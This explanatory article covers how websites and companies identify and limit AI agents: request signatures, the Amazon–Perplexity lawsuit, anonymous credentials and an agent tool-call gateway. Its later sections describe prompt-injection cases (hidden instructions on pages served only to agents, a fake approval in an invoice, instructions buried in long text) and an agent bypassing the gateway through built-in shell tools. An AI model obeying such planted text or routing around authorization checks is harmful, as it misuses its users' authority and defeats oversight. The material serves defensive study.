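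The gap is wide, but Xu and Li wrote the scripts, and they were basic. An attacker who collected enough challenges might be able to reconstruct the templates, so Xu and Li advise services to replace the templates from time to time. A 21% success rate is also high if a client can try again. The better script would pass at least once in five independent attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69%. Xu and Li suggest discarding questions that simple scripts can answer, and a service could also limit the number of attempts.

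Xu and Li acknowledge a further problem, which better questions would not solve. A client can use a model to pass the challenge and then let a script do everything else. Passing takes an average of 1,647 tokens (the units of text that models process), and one pass covers as many requests as the service allows. More frequent challenges would make the client use more tokens, but they would also burden honest agents. Even then, a rival's price monitor that runs on a language model would pass every time.

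Xu and Li also propose a score from 0 to 100 for how confident a service is that a client is an agent. A client scores 100 if it either passes the challenge or presents a verified declaration of the kind Web Bot Auth provides. Accepting the declaration alone fits poorly with their argument that a script can use an authenticated identity. A service that wanted proof of a model's participation would have to challenge clients with verified declarations too.

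### Traffic without signatures

The hardest problem for this approach is how to treat visitors that do not sign. Meunier and Major write that a site cannot infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, since the sender may be a person, a harmless program or a disguised scraper.

A site that blocked every unsigned request would block almost everyone, because people's browsers do not sign their requests. A site could instead demand signatures only from programs, but it would need another way to recognise programs. Rescorla and Barnes describe an arrangement in which a site looks for bot-like traffic and restricts it unless the sender authenticates. The site would again depend on the fingerprints and behavioural scores that signatures were supposed to replace. This approach is also harsh on people flagged by mistake, who can often solve a CAPTCHA but whose ordinary browsers cannot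 provide a signature.

If the site admits unsigned traffic, an evader can avoid identification by not signing. The operator of the disguised client that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity would have had no reason to attach a signature. Meunier and Major accept this limit, since they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. They also note that an operator can abandon one identity and set up another. A list of admitted keys is therefore much stronger than a list of banned keys. A banned operator can return under a new domain, but if the site admits only listed keys, the new identity starts with no privileges.

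In the invented shop described earlier, the filter flagged 90 of the 100 browsing agents, along with 299 people. Suppose 60 of the agents now sign. The shop can recognise those 60 without guessing. At the same rates, the filter flags 36 of the 40 unsigned agents and the same 299 people, so people make up 89% of flagged visitors, up from 77%. Signing helps the shop treat honest agents more accurately, but it doesn't reduce the number of people wrongly flagged.

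This shop also forbids browsing agents, so the 60 that signed only made themselves easier to block. An operator has a reason to sign only if enough sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones. Shops that want agents' business might treat them better, but a publisher that wants no AI visitors has little to offer operators in return for signing.

Signing is also difficult for agents that run on the user's own computer and share the user's browser and connection. If the maker puts its private key inside a browser extension, a user can probably extract the key and sign anything with it. If each user gets a separate key, sites can use it to track that person across the web. The maker could keep the key on its own servers and sign there, but the extension would have to contact those servers before each request, and the maker would learn which sites its users visit. Hosted agents avoid these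 problems because the operator controls the machine, but their data-centre addresses already tend to reveal them.

For these reasons, Meunier and Major recommend that sites keep their existing checks while signing spreads. A site would apply its rules for known operators to signed requests and send everything else through its usual bot filter. This use of signatures is sensible but more modest than replacing guesswork with proof.

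### Who decides which signatures count

Critics fear that voluntary signing will become compulsory in practice. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) describes the concern that if sites come to expect authentication from every bot, new bots will find it harder to get started and some markets may become more concentrated. Some participants in the debate also object that finer control over bots would give sites too much power over how people read the web, including people who use accessibility tools or agents. Others think sites need this power, given the amount of AI traffic they now receive.

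Cloudflare's programme illustrates the fear. Agent Community's critical blog post, *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, reports that applicants must satisfy Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic to be listed. It adds that Cloudflare removes agents from the list when their traffic falls off and restores them when it recovers. The volume threshold could exclude small developers, because an agent that sites block until it is listed may never generate enough traffic to qualify. The post also points out that Cloudflare benefits commercially from checking the signatures, setting the policy and supplying the statistics.

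Defenders reply that the present system already favours large operators. Nottingham explains that sites mostly judge bots by their IP addresses, so a bot that changes addresses loses the reputation it has built up. This hurts developers who rent cloud servers and cannot control which addresses they get. A signature would let them keep their reputation when their addresses change. Meunier and Major add that the protocol needs no prior relationship between an agent and a site. Any site can fetch a public key and check a signature itself, without Cloudflare or any other registry. Agent Community accepts this much and calls request signatures "the right long-term primitive".

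The reply is convincing about the protocol but less so about how sites will use it. A site can easily check an unknown developer's signature, but deciding whether to trust that developer takes work, and the owner of a small shop is unlikely to investigate every new key. They will probably rely on a list that somebody else maintains, and Cloudflare is well placed to supply it. Anonymous credentials would not remove this dependence, because somebody would still have to vet the bots before they received credentials. The working group has promised to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address the effects on the web's openness in its operational guidance. But its charter excludes tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots, which is where a gatekeeper would have the most power.

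## The case for treating an agent as the user it serves

Some agent makers and open-web advocates object to singling out agents at all, whether by their traces or by their signatures. They argue that software acting on a person's instructions is that person's tool, like a browser, so a site that would admit the person should not filter the tool merely because it is automated.

Perplexity made this argument in August 2025, after Corral and colleagues accused it of disguising its crawlers. In a reply quoted in Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet*, Perplexity wrote that user-driven agents fetch a page only when a person asks for something specific, and immediately use the page to answer. It added that a company unable to tell "a helpful digital assistant from a malicious scraper" should not decide which traffic is legitimate.

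That autumn Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop using undisclosed agents in Amazon's store. The demand concerned the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity replied with a blog post, partly reproduced in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*, that compared software to "a wrench in the hands of the user". The post also described agentic software as a kind of labour, like an assistant or an employee. The two comparisons lead to different conclusions, because a shop has little reason to care which browser a customer uses but may decline to deal with somebody's employee. In court, Perplexity relied on the first comparison and called the assistant "mere computer software" with no intent of its own.

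Perplexity sells agents, so support from outside the company counts for more. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection*, warned that Amazon's legal theory would give companies "veto power" over how people use publicly available information on their websites. They wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, and four other organisations. Two of the four have interests of their own, because Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and the Alliance for Responsible Data Collection includes businesses among its members.

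The brief is mainly about an anti-hacking law. Even if Perplexity did not break that law, Amazon might still be entitled to block its software. McSherry and colleagues come closer to Perplexity's wider claim when they argue that letting site owners police the tools people use to reach the web would undermine competition.

### One browser, two ways of operating it

The technical basis for this view is clearest in agents that run on the user's computer. McSherry and colleagues describe Comet as having three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's machine, an optional assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser communicates with the websites the user visits.

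Suppose a customer logs in to Amazon through Comet to buy a coffee grinder. Amazon's server sends the browser a cookie, a unique string of characters tied to her account, which the browser returns with each later request so that she stays logged in. If she then asks the assistant to find a grinder for under $50, it takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as a click. The browser carries out the click and requests the next page with the same cookie, from the same home IP address. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* points out that the browser also identifies itself as Chrome, because Comet is built on Chrome's open-source code. Her password stays on her computer throughout.

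A rule against the assistant therefore restricts how this customer operates her browser. She may open the page in Comet and click on a grinder, but may not have Comet click for her. Perplexity's lawyers compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that a traditional browser passively displays pages, whereas the assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers.

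Perplexity's comparison is accurate about the connection but understates what the assistant does. Autofill types an address the customer has already chosen, whereas an assistant that picks one grinder out of forty makes the choice that the shop's layout, recommendations and advertisements are meant to influence.

The argument is weaker for hosted agents such as Meta's Muse, whose requests come from a machine in a data centre rather than the user's own browser. A shop can block those requests without restricting how people use their browsers at home. Muse's defenders can still argue that it acts for its user.

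Treating an agent as its user helps the shop only if the shop knows something about that user. A rival that sends a price monitor to the coffee grinder's page is also a user, and its software follows its instructions just as a customer's agent does. The shop can limit or close a logged-in customer's account, but for an anonymous visitor it has only an IP address and a browser.

An agent may also serve somebody other than its user. In November 2026 two Comet users sued Perplexity in a proposed class action, as CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reported. They allege that the browser kept collecting the addresses of sites they visited, for the benefit of the assistant, after they had switched the collection off. The claim is unproven, and it would not set agents apart from other software, since sites don't turn away Chrome users over a similar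 claim against Google. In 2025 a jury ordered Google to pay $425.7 million for allegedly collecting browsing data from people who had switched off a tracking feature, a verdict Google has appealed.

### Why an honest agent might not identify itself

An agent's maker can have reasons unrelated to abuse for withholding the agent's name, though filtering companies tend to treat a missing or generic name as a warning sign. The plainest reason is that the site will refuse service. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not permit the company's AI products in its store. If Comet's assistant had then identified itself in its User-Agent string, Amazon could have blocked it by name, and Perplexity would have gained nothing from the disclosure.

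Price is another reason. A shop that can recognise an agent can quote it a different price from the one a person would see. The price might be lower, because an agent can easily check ten competitors, or higher, if the shop expects the agent's user never to look at the page. The user could catch this by opening the page herself, but she sent an agent to avoid doing that. The shop can't discriminate this way if the agent looks like any other customer.

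A dishonest site could go further and change the page itself. Shaked Zychlinski's *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a site that recognises an agent by its fingerprint can show it a page with hidden instructions that work against its user, while human visitors see a harmless version. A user who later checks the page will find nothing wrong, nor will a security scanner that the site treats as an ordinary visitor. Declaring a name would make this attack easier, but withholding it does not prevent the attack, because the site can recognise the agent from the same traces that a filter uses. Only an agent that closely resembles a person's browser is safe. Any progress in detecting agents therefore helps hostile sites as well as legitimate gateways.

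Some of these reasons justify secrecy better than others. Hiding to avoid a trap or an inflated price protects the user from being cheated, but hiding because a site has openly refused to deal with agents defeats the site's policy, and whether that is acceptable is the point in dispute. An agent could also sign its requests to well-known shops and stay anonymous on unfamiliar sites, although this would expose it to whatever those shops chose to do with the information.

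### What site owners say they stand to lose

Perplexity said Amazon was hostile to AI agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* puts Amazon's ad business at $69 billion. Losing ad views would hurt a news site even more. Amazon still earns money when an agent buys a grinder, but an ad-funded publisher may earn nothing when an agent reads an article.

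In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) wrote that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery, but he did not mention advertising. An appeals court later found this evidence of harm weak, partly because the customers had chosen to use the assistant.

Site owners also object to the load that automated visitors put on their servers. This is a better argument against crawlers than against browsing agents. An agent that opens six product pages for one customer puts about as much load on the shop's servers as the customer would have, and browsing agents still account for very little traffic. The argument against browsing agents could become stronger if they routinely open hundreds of pages to make one purchase.

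Account security is a more serious concern. Kaba cited press reports that attackers could manipulate Comet through planted instructions and phishing pages. It is only partly reassuring that Perplexity never receives the customer's password, because an attacker who misleads an assistant inside a logged-in browser doesn't need it. The assistant can already see the account and place orders. But Amazon's evidence in court was thin. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity also said it had fixed the problems.

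Amazon's last argument is that it has a right to set the terms on which other businesses deal with its store, whether or not it can prove harm. Its conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of the parts of the site that need a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

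The comparison fits an earlier Perplexity product. According to Kaba, in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a handful of Amazon accounts that it managed, which made returns difficult. Perplexity was then an intermediary, like the delivery app, and Kaba writes that it agreed to stop. Comet is different because the customer buys from Amazon through her own account. Amazon also sells its own agentic AI products, so its terms determine whether competitors' assistants can work in its store.

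### Amazon's suit over Comet

The dispute became a lawsuit after Amazon tried to block Comet. Kaba writes that Amazon first noticed the assistant's activity in its store in the summer of 2025, and that Perplexity had tried to conceal it by identifying Comet as Google Chrome. In early August Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant openly. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked Comet. According to Kaba, Perplexity knowingly got around the block within 24 hours by releasing a new version.

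The Chrome description proves little, since it may be the browser's default. Changing the software to defeat a block would be much harder to explain innocently, but the appeals court noted that the two companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the User-Agent string after the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon called Perplexity's conduct trespass by "code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

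Amazon relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company had used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, held that Facebook could still withdraw the company's access, and that the company broke the law by continuing after a formal demand to stop (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). Perplexity answered that only its users, not Perplexity itself, had accessed Amazon's computers.

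On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. As evidence of the required loss, she cited the hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. She had earlier indicated that the case was close. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order eight days later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

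On August 4 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that to "access" a computer under the federal law means to enter it, and that the customer enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions but never communicate directly with Amazon's. The assistant could not be the offender either, because the law punishes "whoever" gains access, and the assistant is a tool, not a person.

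Smith found *Power Ventures* less helpful than Amazon had hoped, because the court in that case had assumed there was access without discussing it. He also applied the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. He reasoned that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, Perplexity's customers might be criminally liable for helping.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court. According to Constantin, Amazon accuses Perplexity in the new complaint of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and relies more on contract law.

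The case is still open. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Those claims could matter a good deal if the mobile assistant works differently from the desktop one, because the August ruling depended on which computer contacts Amazon's computers.

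### What the courts decided about permission

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accessed" Amazon's computers under the two anti-hacking laws. Smith stressed that the ruling was limited to the evidence before the court. He left open whether a company could control its assistant so closely that the company itself gained access. A hosted agent like Muse might raise that question, because its maker runs the machine that contacts the shop.

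The ruling gives customers no right to use an agent in a shop. Smith added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its users. The court accepted a central premise of the user-agency view, that the customer is the one who visits the shop, but did not accept the conclusion that the shop must tolerate the agent. The premise can also work against the customer, because as the visitor she is bound by Amazon's conditions, which forbid undeclared agents.

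Amazon already argues this way. In September 2026 it began blocking the agent Muse, and people who sent it to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon could in principle enforce those conditions by closing accounts, but it would lose customers who had come to buy something.

### What the case shows about enforcement

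No court has had to decide whether Amazon is technically able to keep agents out, and the evidence is mixed. Amazon identified Comet in August 2025 even though the browser identified itself as Chrome and used its users' home connections. Something else must have revealed it, but Kaba does not say what. The first block worked, but by Amazon's account it lasted no more than a day. An agent's maker can update its software as quickly as a shop can update its filter. Kaba complains that Amazon had to repeat its investigation after Perplexity got around the block.

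Amazon later alleged that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's, according to Cooley. This may be true of Comet's later versions. Amazon also had a reason to emphasise it, since a company that can block an agent itself has less need of an injunction.

Muse seems to have been easier to stop. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing, yet Amazon started blocking it the same month Meta launched it. Amazon may have been able to detect Muse from its data-centre addresses alone, which a local agent like Comet does not use. The message Muse's users received shows that the gateway caught some visits, but not how many others got through.

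## The case for limiting actions instead of classifying visitors

Amazon says its first block on Comet lasted no more than a day, because it depended on recognising software that Perplexity could change. A gateway can avoid this problem by setting the same limits for everyone. A shop can sell each customer at most two coffee grinders, or show each visitor at most a hundred prices a day, without knowing whether the visitor is a person, an agent or a script.

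Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) makes this argument for websites. The company writes that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and that site owners want to know other things, such as whether a crawler's load is proportionate to the traffic it sends back. This is a notable concession because Cloudflare sells bot detection. But it also calls the ability to detect automation critical, so it would keep its bot filter and add limits on actions.

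### What a rate limit counts

A rate limit restricts how many requests a visitor can make in a fixed period, such as a minute or a day. The gateway counts each visitor's requests, refuses any over the limit, and resets the count when the next period begins. This needs no machine-learning model or training labels, but the gateway must decide which visitor to count each request against.

Without accounts, a site usually counts requests by IP address. One address may serve a single shopper or thousands of people behind the same VPN. Cloudflare describes a common adjustment, in which a site that allows each client 10 requests a second allows 100 from an address it believes many people share. The site has to guess which addresses are shared, so it is still partly classifying visitors. Counting by address also treats a rival with 400 home addresses as 400 visitors. If each address is allowed a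 hundred prices a day, the rival can copy a catalogue of 40,000 products every day without exceeding the limit.

Cloudflare argues that this weakness reflects a wider trade-off, which it calls the rate limit trilemma. A system for controlling access can be decentralised, meaning that no central body decides who takes part. It can be anonymous, so that sites don't learn who their visitors are. It can also be accountable, so that misbehaviour has lasting consequences for the visitor. Cloudflare says a system can have only two of the three:

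- **Decentralised and anonymous.** This is how the web works by default. A blocked visitor gets a new account or address and starts again with a clean record.
- **Decentralised and accountable.** Visitors log in, often through an account with another company. They give up their anonymity, and the other company learns which sites they use.
- **Anonymous and accountable.** Somebody has to make and enforce rules about who may vouch for visitors. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that achieves both properties for the same party.

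Cloudflare supports the trilemma with examples, not a proof, but the reasoning is plausible. A penalty only works if the visitor can't easily replace the penalised identity. Identities must therefore be scarce, and if sites aren't allowed to see them, a third party has to keep them scarce. Cloudflare also insists that the open web cannot give up decentralisation. It wants many independent parties to vouch for visitors, with no single gatekeeper, but admits it doesn't yet fully know how to build such a system.

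### Proving a limit without giving a name

Anonymous credentials are an attempt to combine anonymity with accountability. The simplest kind already works at scale. Cloudflare has accepted tokens from a system called Privacy Pass since 2019 and handles billions a day, mostly for services that hide their users' IP addresses. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how the same system could limit AI agents. Suppose each user of a shopping assistant may open 100 pages an hour:

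1. The shopper logs in to the assistant's maker, which checks that she has not used up her allowance and lets her software request tokens from an issuer.
2. Her software picks a random string *k* and disguises it, a step called blinding.
3. The issuer signs the disguised string without being able to read *k*.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature *σ* on *k* itself. The pair (*k*, *σ*) is one token.
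5. The software sends the token to the shop with a page request. The shop checks the signature and checks that nobody has used *k* before, then serves the page and records *k*.

The third and fourth steps look impossible, but they need only a little arithmetic. In a simplified version based on RSA, a widely used signature method, everyone knows two numbers, *n* and *e*, and only the issuer knows a third, *d*. All calculations keep just the remainder after division by *n*. The numbers are chosen so that raising any value to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original value. The issuer's signature on *k* is *k*^*d*. To get it without revealing *k*, the software picks a random number *r* and sends *k* · *r*^*e*. The issuer raises this to the power *d*:

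(*k* · *r*^*e*)^*d* = *k*^*d* · *r*

The software divides by *r* to get the finished signature, *k*^*d*. The issuer has seen neither *k* nor this signature, so it cannot recognise the token when the shop receives it.

The shop learns that some user still had allowance left, but not which user, and it cannot link two of her tokens. It might still link her visits through her IP address, a cookie or the timing of those visits, since the tokens don't hide these.

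The shop has to trust the issuer, and both have to trust the assistant's maker, because a maker that gave each user ten thousand tokens would make the limit meaningless. Makers also have a reason to give paying customers more tokens. In 2025 Cloudflare answered that a maker that did so would risk its reputation, since the issuer could stop trusting it. But in its 2026 post, Cloudflare conceded that sites have no way to report how good an issuer's tokens are. Until they do, the risk of a bad reputation cannot restrain makers or issuers.

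Privacy Pass also adds about half a kilobyte of traffic per token, and a site that catches an abuser can refuse the current request but cannot cancel the abuser's remaining tokens. Engineers at the IETF are working on two replacements. With the first, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun and Wood, 2025), a client obtains one credential and can present it a fixed number of times, and nobody can link the presentations to each other. An agent that opens many pages in parallel can present the credential in several requests at once.

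The second, Anonymous Credit Tokens, puts a hidden counter inside the credential. At each visit, the client gives a zero-knowledge proof that the counter is above zero, without revealing its value. The site then issues a new credential with a lower count. If the site detects abuse, it can decline to issue the next credential, which cuts off the visitor without identifying them. However, the client must finish one request before starting another.

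In their current form, both schemes require the site and the issuer to hold the same secret key. Cloudflare says, for example, that only sites behind Cloudflare could accept credentials it issued. Versions that any site can check are possible but less efficient.

Anonymity also rules out some policies. Rescorla and Barnes use the multiple-presentation credential in their proposal for anonymous bots, and state that it cannot support lists of admitted or banned bots or audits of a bot's behaviour. A shop could limit each agent to reading a hundred prices a day, but could not ban an agent that misused the prices.

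### Who vouches for the visitor

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. According to TechSpot, sites with good evidence that a user is a real person would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could present to other sites to show that a person, or an agent acting for one, is behind a visit. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* gives logins and purchase history as examples of such evidence. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* presents the scheme as a way to spare people CAPTCHAs and logins while keeping the web anonymous by default.

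The site rud.is (2026) objected that many legitimate visitors have no relationship with any issuer, including feed readers, archive crawlers, security researchers and users of the anonymity network Tor. It also predicted that criminals would farm tokens through large numbers of accounts. Issuers could respond by requiring proof from the device's hardware, but that would shut out people with older or unusual devices. Cloudflare had acknowledged a similar danger in April, and proposed abandoning the approach if approval from particular manufacturers became the only usable signal. The objection about farming is hard to answer. Farmed accounts would give criminals a supply of tokens, just as residential proxies give them a supply of IP addresses, although 400 convincing accounts probably cost more than 400 addresses.

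Engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare have drafted a design that would let sites respond to abuse (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*). The user gets an endorsement from an "anchor", which already knows them, and exchanges it for a credential from a "moderator", which controls access to a site. The credential contains a hidden record of the user's standing. At each visit, the moderator learns only whether that standing is good enough, and it can then raise or lower it. The moderator accepts each endorsement only once, so an abuser cannot reuse it to get a fresh credential.

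An agent can present its user's credential. If the agent breaks a site's rules, the user's standing falls without the site learning who she is. This gives users a reason to choose agents that follow the rules, but a user may also lose standing over an agent's mistake that she couldn't have foreseen.

### Delegation through the agent's operator

A hosted agent such as Muse brings back the problem of the shared signing key, since a site may be unable to tell the agent's users apart. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 5, 2026) proposes that the intermediary tell sites something about the users behind it. Cloudflare developed this proposal, Trusted Agent Delegation, with Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID identity credential. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells the proposal's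 main example, in which one of the four clients of a personal assistant named Ezra is guessing passwords at a bank. The bank can stop this only by banning Ezra, which locks out her other three clients.

The proposal has four levels of identification, and a site would choose one according to the risk of the action:

| Level | What the site receives | Whom it can limit or block |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | The whole agent |
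| Session | An identifier for one running copy of the agent | That session |
| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | One user across sessions |
| Unique | A third party's identifier that is the same everywhere, such as a government ID | One person, whichever agent they use |

With account identifiers, a shop could limit each of an assistant's million users to looking up a hundred prices a day. Session identifiers would be weaker, because a user who reached the limit could start a new session. When a site reported an abusive user, the assistant's operator would have to act, as email providers do with reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it verifies an operator.

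The site would still depend on the operator's honesty, since the operator assigns most of the account identifiers and profits from its users. Tools for Humanity also has a stake in the result, because its World ID would qualify for the highest level. Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the coalition has not named its members and that the proposal mainly concerns agents hosted away from the user's device. Biometric Update found no timetable for the next steps.

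A stable identifier also makes it easier to track a person. After the IETF's San Francisco meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents at all, and what identifying them means for the people they act for. An anonymous credential would be enough to enforce a daily limit and would reveal less than a stable identifier, but if a purchase is disputed, the shop needs to know which customer authorised it.

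### One tool call through a company's gateway

A company that puts a gateway between its own agents and its tools avoids much of this trouble, because it already knows its users and can decide which routes exist. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an open-source gateway of this kind. It works with any agent software that can call tools over ordinary web requests or the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

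Suppose a buyer at a retailer asks a purchasing agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 200 coffee grinders.

**Verifying the credential.** The buyer's software sends her message to the gateway with a tag, *t* = HMAC(*K*, *m*). HMAC is a standard checksum that nobody can compute without the secret key *K*, which the buyer shares with the gateway. The text *m* contains her user identifier, the session identifier, a checksum of her message, a timestamp and a nonce. The gateway computes the tag itself and checks that the two match. To prevent replays, it rejects a message if the timestamp is more than 300 seconds off, by default, and never accepts the same nonce twice.

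**Matching the call to a user and a task.** The gateway ties the session to the buyer and marks her message as active for a limited time. When the agent calls the payment tool, its software must cite the session and that message, and the gateway looks up the user in its own records. aiAuthZ stores the message but ignores its content when deciding on a call, so it can confirm that she sent a message recently but not that she wanted a payment. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a credential that could fill this gap. The user would issue the agent a credential listing the permitted actions and the contexts in which they apply.

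The gateway first checks whether the buyer's role may use the payment tool, and refuses any tool the policy doesn't mention. It then checks the details of the call. aiAuthZ has rules for file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the size of anything written, and Kodathala added a list of known payees for a banking test. Finally, the gateway checks how often the company's agents have used the tool.

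aiAuthZ returns only "allow" or "deny", with a reason, before the tool runs. Another gateway could hold a doubtful call until the buyer confirms it, which would suit a first payment to a new supplier. But a buyer who has to approve forty calls a day may stop reading them.

aiAuthZ also records each decision in a log. Every entry includes a checksum of the one before, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain.

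Suppose the supplier's invoice contains a hidden claim that the company's owner has approved payment to a new account. The model may treat the claim as true and try to pay. The gateway never reads the invoice. It takes the user's identity from the signed message and her permissions from a policy on a separate machine. The agent has no credentials to read or change that policy. The claim therefore cannot influence the decision, and the gateway blocks the payment because the account is not on the list.

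Verifying the user stops an attacker from using somebody else's authority, but it doesn't stop the attacker from misusing the buyer's own. If a hidden line tells the buyer's agent to pay the usual supplier twice, both payments come from a genuine session and go to an approved account. Only a limit on the amount or frequency of payments could stop the second one.

### How aiAuthZ performed

Kodathala first measured how often models refuse such attacks without a gateway. He gave 15 models eight scenarios based on *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking agents that had email, files and other tools. He ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if the model made the dangerous call even once. Of the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, Fable 5 refused every attack, and the two weakest refused 38%. The most expensive, Opus 4.8,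 refused half.

With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala points out that this follows from the set-up, because he registered the caller as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. The result is useful because it was the same for every model. In another test, he buried a malicious instruction in up to 48,000 tokens of harmless text. Some models that had refused the short version obeyed the long one, but the gateway blocked all 12 attempts because it doesn't read the surrounding text.

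A comparison on nine cases from the same study is more informative about the design. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the details of each call blocked four. In the other five, an attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needed. A gateway that can't identify the caller must allow such a tool to everyone or to no one. A version with only delegation tokens blocked none of the nine, though such tokens are meant to work alongside a policy.

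The banking test, from a benchmark called AgentDojo, used two models with 20 attack pairings for each. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% on both models. Neither model had completed an attack even without a defence, so there was little for the gateway to improve. Kodathala attributes the seven blocks to the list of payees, which any gateway could apply.

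Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while a model's reply took more than a second. The decision time doesn't include network delay, which a gateway on another machine would add. Kodathala, the sole author, tested his own system against simplified versions that he also wrote. He has published the code and transcripts, so others can check the results.

### Calls the gateway misses or misreads

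A gateway cannot stop a call that bypasses it. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. He offers a program that looks for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's, and a network set-up that forces all of the agent's outbound traffic through the gateway. His strongest remedy is to keep passwords and keys on the gateway and add them to a call only after the gateway approves it, so that an agent that bypasses the gateway has nothing to log in with.

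Another weakness is that a gateway may inspect only the first part of a long request to save time and memory. If it reads only the first 64 kilobytes, an attacker can put 64 kilobytes of harmless text in front of a forbidden instruction. The safe response is to refuse any request too long to inspect in full, although this blocks some large but legitimate uploads. aiAuthZ's limit on the size of writes helps only if the gateway can read all of any write within that limit.

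The request can also change after inspection. By default, aiAuthZ approves or denies a call but leaves the agent's own software to make it, so compromised software could get approval for one payment and send another. An optional mode prevents this by having the gateway send the approved call itself. Even then, an approved web address may redirect to a forbidden one, or an approved file name may be a link to a protected file. The gateway would have to check where the request ends up as well as what it contains.

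An agent can still misuse its permissions even if the gateway inspects every call perfectly. Kodathala acknowledges that a series of permitted calls can add up to something the company would never have allowed. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and email a supplier could send the supplier those records a few at a time. A rule against emailing anything from the customer database would stop this, but the gateway would have to track where data came from across calls, and aiAuthZ checks each call separately. Limits also can't reveal a purpose hidden within permitted actions.

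### Limits on a public page

Limits work best for rules about conduct that a gateway can detect and attribute to someone, such as how much a buyer may spend, which accounts she may pay or how many grinders one customer may order. These rules apply regardless of the agent's name or claims. Limits cannot enforce "no AI agents", because they admit any agent that stays within them, and they cannot control what a visitor does with a page after receiving it.

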